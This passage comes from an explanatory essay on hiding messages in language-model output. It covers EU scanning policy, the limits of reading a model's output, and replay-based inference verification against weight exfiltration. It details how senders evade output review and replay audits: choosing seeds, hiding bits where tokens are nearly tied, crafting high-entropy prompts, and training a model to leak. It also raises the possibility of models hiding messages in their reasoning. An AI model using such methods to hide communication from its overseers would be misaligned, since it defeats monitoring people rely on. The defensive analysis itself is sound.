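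The EU has been negotiating permanent rules since 2022. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that the Parliament insists that companies monitor only particular users, with a judge's permission. Many member states want to let companies keep searching everyone's unencrypted messages if they choose. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) summarises a German diplomatic cable in which at least nine countries support searches for known images, new images and grooming.

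Until late November, the negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out. On 2 December, Reuter (2026) reported in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that a leaked proposal from Ireland, which currently chairs the Council, would remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the voluntary scheme. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning, in which software checks messages on the user's phone before the app encrypts them. The negotiators plan to finish on 8 December, but had still not agreed on important points when Reuter wrote.

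Client-side scanning would do little against steganography. If someone hid a message in a hotel review, the scanner would see only an innocent review, as any other observer would. If someone hid an illegal picture inside a landscape, the scanner would compute the landscape's fingerprint and find no match. Client-side scanning mainly catches people who make no effort to hide, which may still make it worthwhile for child protection but doesn't justify using it against careful senders.

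### The costs for everyone else

Supporters of scanning have a serious case when the target is known abuse material, but that case does not extend to hidden messages. The European Parliament credits voluntary scanning with helping to identify and rescue victims, and the Internet Watch Foundation, a child protection organisation, calls the matching of known images effective and privacy-preserving. A person can also easily confirm a fingerprint match by looking at the picture. For hidden messages, there is no database to search, and no one can confirm a suspicion without the key.

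The harm to privacy would be at least as great. The European Parliament accepts that even voluntary scanning interferes with the privacy of all users. It requires companies to keep false alarms as low as possible and to publish their error rates. A company searching for hidden messages could hardly do this, since it would rarely learn which of its alarms were false. Breyer (2026), who campaigns against the scanning plans, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. Their objection would apply more strongly to a less accurate search.

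A platform that rewrites every message at least doesn't accuse anyone, so no innocent person has to explain a false alarm to the police. But it has to read every message to rewrite it, so it would have to give up end-to-end encryption or run the rewriter on people's phones.

It would also attribute to people words they didn't write. In the simulation with the adaptive sender, Dimgba and Williams scored how similar the clean answers were before and after the defence. The average was 0.987, where 1 means identical in meaning, but two thirds of those answers had not changed at all. The rewritten ones averaged 0.960, and the lowest scored 0.924. The same small model did both the rewriting and the scoring, and no people judged the results. A high score also can't establish that every fact survived, because dropping the word "not" from a warning about a hotel's shellfish might change the score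 very little.

Even a perfectly accurate paraphrase would be unacceptable for much ordinary writing, such as a poem, a witness statement or an apology. It would be hard to justify imposing paraphrasing on millions of people to stop a practice with no confirmed cases.

Rewriting makes more sense where a single organisation owns the text. A company that fears its own chatbot is leaking secrets in its answers, the situation Dimgba and Williams set out to study, can paraphrase every answer without changing any person's words. It would still have to check that the paraphrases were correct and that the delay and extra computing, which the experiment didn't measure, were acceptable. An employer with a few highly confidential projects could similarly recompress every picture sent outside the company. Recompression would probably have ruined the files that Zheng hid in his pictures, and his colleagues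 would hardly have noticed the change.

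## Does reading a model's output show what it communicates?

An organisation that doesn't want to rewrite what its model produces can still read it. It can run a filter over every answer, have auditors go through the logs, or ask employees to look at a few conversations a day. These reviews rest on the transparency assumption, which is the assumption that a reviewer who reads a model's output sees everything it communicates. As an argument, it runs:

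1. The reviewer sees the whole output.
2. A text means what it appears to say.
3. Statistical checks catch the exceptions.
4. So output that looks harmless is harmless.

This is reasonable if nobody is trying to evade the review. Someone with a key and some control over the model's word choices can undermine all three premises.

### The premises against a sender with a key

The reviewer sees nearly all of the text, except for invisible characters, which software can reveal or delete. But he can't see why the model chose one word over another. When a review calls the staff "helpful", he can't tell whether the model chose that word over "friendly" by chance or to encode an encrypted message. The host in Simmons's example had the same problem with the two valid forms of a report.

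Norelli and Bronstein question whether a text means what it appears to say. They argue that until recently, human intention lay behind all writing, so readers learned to treat a text as evidence of what somebody meant. They compare the output of Calgacus, their method for hiding one text in another, to *La Disparition*, Georges Perec's novel written without the letter "e". Some readers can't believe that Perec meant his sentences, because he may only have been following the rule. Likewise, every word in the boar recipe follows a rule unrelated to cooking.

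A cook could still follow most of the recipe. Its apparent meaning is real, even if it may not be the only one, so reviewing it is still useful. A filter that removes instructions for making a weapon protects everyone who would have read them in plain language, whether or not the same text also carries a message for someone with a key.

Statistical checks catch careless senders, but they often miss crude schemes, such as the synonym messages that Dimgba and Williams tested. They can't catch a distribution-preserving scheme that the sender uses correctly. Better detectors won't change this, because the proof by Hopper and colleagues also covers detectors that nobody has invented yet.

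Reading a model's output therefore shows what it communicates to ordinary readers, but not what it communicates to a receiver who has the key. How much a reader can miss depends on who controls the model's choice of words.

### Who chooses the words

| Who hides the message | What that person controls | Who could check the word choices | Value of reading the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| User of a hosted chatbot | The prompt, and sometimes the random seed | The provider | High |
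| Insider or intruder at a provider | The software that picks the words | The provider, if it has a clean copy of the model | Low without further checks |
| Company running its own model | Everything | Usually nobody outside the company | Lowest |

The assumption that reading a model's output shows what it communicates is strongest for users of a hosted chatbot, because the provider samples the words and can read any request to hide a message in them. A message that a user adds by editing the answer later isn't in the model's output.

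People can still send a hidden message if the service lets them set the random seed, the number from which the software calculates all its "random" numbers. The same seed always gives the same sequence. Mächtle, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Steganography Without Modification*, used the seed as the message. The sender picks a 32-bit seed, enough to encode four characters, and lets an ordinary model generate text as usual. The receiver tries all 4.3 billion possible seeds and keeps the one that fits the text.

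When the receiver knew the prompt, searching for the seed recovered the message from 300 tokens in under 35 seconds on a single graphics card, with up to 100% accuracy depending on the model and the kind of text. Without the prompt, the search needed 600 to 800 tokens. An observer can run the same search, but the result won't show whether the text hides a message, because every text the software generates has a seed and an encrypted message looks like any other seed.

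The receiver needs the same model, or a service that reveals its token probabilities. Some providers no longer reveal these probabilities. In August 2026, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr found no field for them in Anthropic's interface and no mention of them in OpenAI's feature list for GPT-5.6, and Google had marked its controls for Gemini 3 as deprecated (*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, 2026). A provider can block this method completely by choosing the seed itself.

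The assumption that reading a model's output shows what it communicates is weakest when a company runs its own model, because the company controls the model, the prompt, the seed, the software and the logs. Norelli and Bronstein point out that such a company could publish answers that look compliant to any reviewer but contain quite different answers for customers who know how to extract them. An outside reviewer would have only the text, which the company designed to pass the review.

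An insider at a provider, such as an employee or an intruder who has taken over one of the servers, falls in between. Dimgba and Williams describe two ways an insider could hide messages in the model's answers. The insider can change the software that picks the words, or intercept the answers on their way out and use a separate copy of the model to put a message into them. Customers and moderators who read the answers would notice nothing in either case, but the provider can use its clean copy of the model to work out what the server should have written.

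Reviewers also read the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. Any message hidden there would be hidden by the model itself, so results on human senders show that text can carry hidden messages, but not that models hide messages in their reasoning.

### Safeguards that depend on reading and safeguards that don't

Output filters, audits of logs and human spot checks all judge a text by its readable content, so they can all miss a hidden message. A filter that looks for credit card numbers will find one written in digits, but not one encoded in the word choices of a friendly email. Without the key, there may be nothing in the text for even a more attentive reader or a more capable model to notice. Logs can still be useful later, because investigators who seize a key can decode old messages, as the FBI did with the Russian agents' pictures.

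Hidden messages do less to weaken controls on who may run a model, what data it can reach and where its output goes, because these controls don't require anyone to judge a text. An employee who can't open the customer database can't leak it, however good the hiding method. Letting a server send answers only to known customers limits who could receive a hidden message, and limiting how many tokens it can send also limits the number of hidden bits.

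These controls also have weaknesses. Access rules do not stop people who have legitimate access, as Zheng had to some of General Electric's designs. Rules about destinations fail if they are too coarse. The SesameOp intruders, for example, sent their commands through OpenAI's servers. If the output goes to a public website, anybody could be the receiver.

### Running the model again

A provider can check an answer more thoroughly than by reading it if it records the prompt, model version and random seed for every answer. Suppose the model gives "friendly" a probability of 0.6 and "helpful" 0.4, and the software writes "friendly" whenever its random number is below 0.6. If an auditor uses the seed to calculate that the number at this point was 0.3, an honest server must have written "friendly", and an answer with "helpful" there was not generated as recorded. The choice has 0.971 bits of entropy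 for anyone without the seed and none for the auditor.

The auditor can feed the prompt and the finished answer into the model together and get the probabilities for every position in one pass, rather than generating the answer word by word. He then applies the recorded random numbers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this typically makes checking a short answer three to five times as efficient as generating it. One changed word also doesn't throw off the later comparisons, because the auditor judges each word given the text the server actually sent before it.

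If an honest server always reproduced its answers exactly, a sender could not hide anything in the word choices. Exact reproduction is possible under controlled conditions. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of graphics processor all matched bit for bit. But the model's raw scores differed by about 0.0000001 between two types of processor.

Large services usually run on mixed hardware and handle many requests at once, so the rounding differences that can garble a hidden message also disturb a replay. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, although the software always took the most likely word. In *MarginGate* (2026), changing how many requests the server handled together altered 0.32% to 0.59% of tokens on two Llama models. Karvonen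 and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched with a shared seed, and that where tokens didn't match, there were usually only two or three alternatives.

The auditor has to accept these differences, and a sender can hide bits among them. If the auditor would accept any of k tokens at some point in the text, the sender can hide at most log₂ k bits there, which is zero bits for one token and one bit for two. The sum of these limits is the most the whole text can hide, whatever method the sender uses. If the limit averaged 0.01 bits per token, 1,000 tokens could hide at most 10 bits, enough to pick one of 1,024 messages that the sender and receiver had agreed on beforehand.

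A replay, which reruns the model with the same prompt and seed, confirms only that the server followed its instructions. If a user openly asks for a review whose sentences spell out a name, the replay will match, and someone has to read the prompt to see the problem. A site also can't replay a review that a stranger generated on a laptop, because it has no record of the prompt or the seed.

### How many bits are left

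Rinberg and colleagues considered an intruder on a server who smuggles out the model's own files inside its answers to customers. In tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, replaying the answers limited the intruder to less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum amount of hidden data, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. They estimate that if the service sends out a terabyte of text a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days with this check, instead of about one.

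The 200-fold slowdown overstates the effect on a careful sender. Its baseline is the theoretical maximum of about 17 bits per token, which the intruder could reach only by choosing freely from the whole vocabulary and sending gibberish. A sender who wants the text to look normal starts from much less, such as the 2.66 bits per token that SparSamp hid with Llama-3. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, measured a ceiling of 0.068 bits per token for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model under replay. The two experiments used different settings, but together they suggest a reduction of about 40-fold, which is still large.

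Kezins also found that the ceiling depends on who writes the prompts. Replay leaves more room for hidden data where the model is less certain, so an outside accomplice can raise the ceiling by asking for text that is hard to predict. The most effective prompts, which requested text such as blocks of random characters or mixtures of several alphabets, raised it from between 0.067 and 0.119 bits per token on ordinary prompts to between 0.145 and 0.286, and cut the slowdown to between 60-fold and 118-fold. An ordinary reader might be useful again here, since a customer who keeps asking for pages of random characters is fairly conspicuous. One-word prompts, which Kezins had expected to help the sender, had the opposite effect on the smaller models.

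The auditor also has to decide how many mismatches are too many. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues replayed honest answers from four models and found mismatches in 0.40% to 1.75% of tokens. Between 41% and 87% of answers had at least one, so an auditor who raised the alarm at any mismatch would accuse an honest server almost immediately. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested a rule from Rinberg and colleagues, which sorts tokens into safe, suspicious and dangerous ones but leaves each provider to decide when to act. When set to raise the alarm at the first dangerous token, the rule flagged nearly every honest server and missed every sender who didn't know the seed.

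The proposed alternative is a running score that starts at 1 and rises when mismatches are more frequent than in traffic without hidden messages. It rises especially when mismatches occur where one word was much more probable than the others, because rounding is unlikely to explain them. An alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. However long the monitoring lasts, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, provided that the prompts, the model and the hardware stay the same as during calibration.

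A sender who didn't know the seed and hid 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token set off this alarm in every simulated run, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. A sender who knew the seed was much harder to detect, because they could work out where two words were nearly tied and hide bits only there. On Qwen3-32B, this sender still set off the alarm in every run at 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, where honest replays are noisier, the sender never set it off within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token.

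| Situation | Hidden bits per token | Hidden bits in 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No replay, SparSamp on Llama-3 | 2.66 | 2,660 |
| Ceiling under replay, prompts chosen to help the sender (Kezins) | 0.145–0.286 | 145–286 |
| Ceiling under replay, ordinary prompts (Kezins) | 0.067–0.119 | 67–119 |
| Highest rate tested on Qwen3-30B-A3B with a known seed, never caught (Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues) | 0.030 | 30 |

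At 0.030 bits per token, the 250 answers in that test could have carried about 2,100 bits. This is far too slow for stealing a model, which might be out of date before the thief had the whole file, so replay is a strong defence against the theft of large files. But a 128-bit encryption key would fit into about 15 answers, so replay does little to prevent the theft of short secrets such as keys and passwords.

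### What the auditor has to trust

All of these figures assume that the rest of the system is sound. Rinberg and colleagues set out what the auditor takes for granted:

| What the auditor trusts | What a sender could do otherwise |
|---|---|
| The checking server runs the right model and software | Take over both servers and make them agree |
| The log contains every answer exactly as it went out | Log the honest answer and send a different one |
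| Nobody can predict which answers the auditor will check | Hide messages only in the others |
| The sender can't influence the seed | Put the message in the seed |
| Answers carry information only in their words | Signal through the timing of the replies |
| The checking server doesn't leak | Steal the model from there instead |

With the method of Mächtle and colleagues, an insider who chooses the seeds can hide 32 bits in each answer, and every token will still match on replay, so recording the seed isn't enough. The seed has to come from a source the insider can't control. The provider also has to limit how often the server can restart an answer, because a sender who can keep retrying can wait for a seed that suits the message.

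Auditors can save a lot of work by checking an unpredictable sample of answers. If 1% of answers contain a hidden message, an auditor who picks 460 at random has a 99% chance of including at least one. The auditor may still not recognise it, because the evidence in a single answer may be very weak. To have the same chance of including at least 100 such answers, the auditor would have to check 12,460.

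Providers have a reason to use replay even if nobody is hiding anything, because it also exposes software faults. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and caused stray Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts.

Replay does little to catch a company that sends hidden messages through its own model. The auditor needs the model's files, the sampling software and the seed, so outsiders can't check a company that keeps its model secret. If the company serves an open-weight model, customers can request answers with all randomness switched off and compare them with the output of their own copy, but a dishonest company could leave hidden messages out of those answers. It could also train the model to produce the hidden messages, and a replay would then reproduce them. Rinberg and colleagues say their scheme doesn't cover a model whose intended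 behaviour includes leaking its files.

Cryptographic proofs could remove some of the need for trust. The company would supply a proof that it had run a particular model correctly, and the auditor could check the proof without repeating the calculation. These proofs are still very slow to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) saves time by proving only a random sample of the steps. For the small model TinyLlama and the prompt "The sky is", this took 277 seconds instead of 1,256, but the sample had only an 11% chance of including any particular false step. Even a complete proof would show only that the company ran the model it had committed to. The company could still have trained that model to hide messages.
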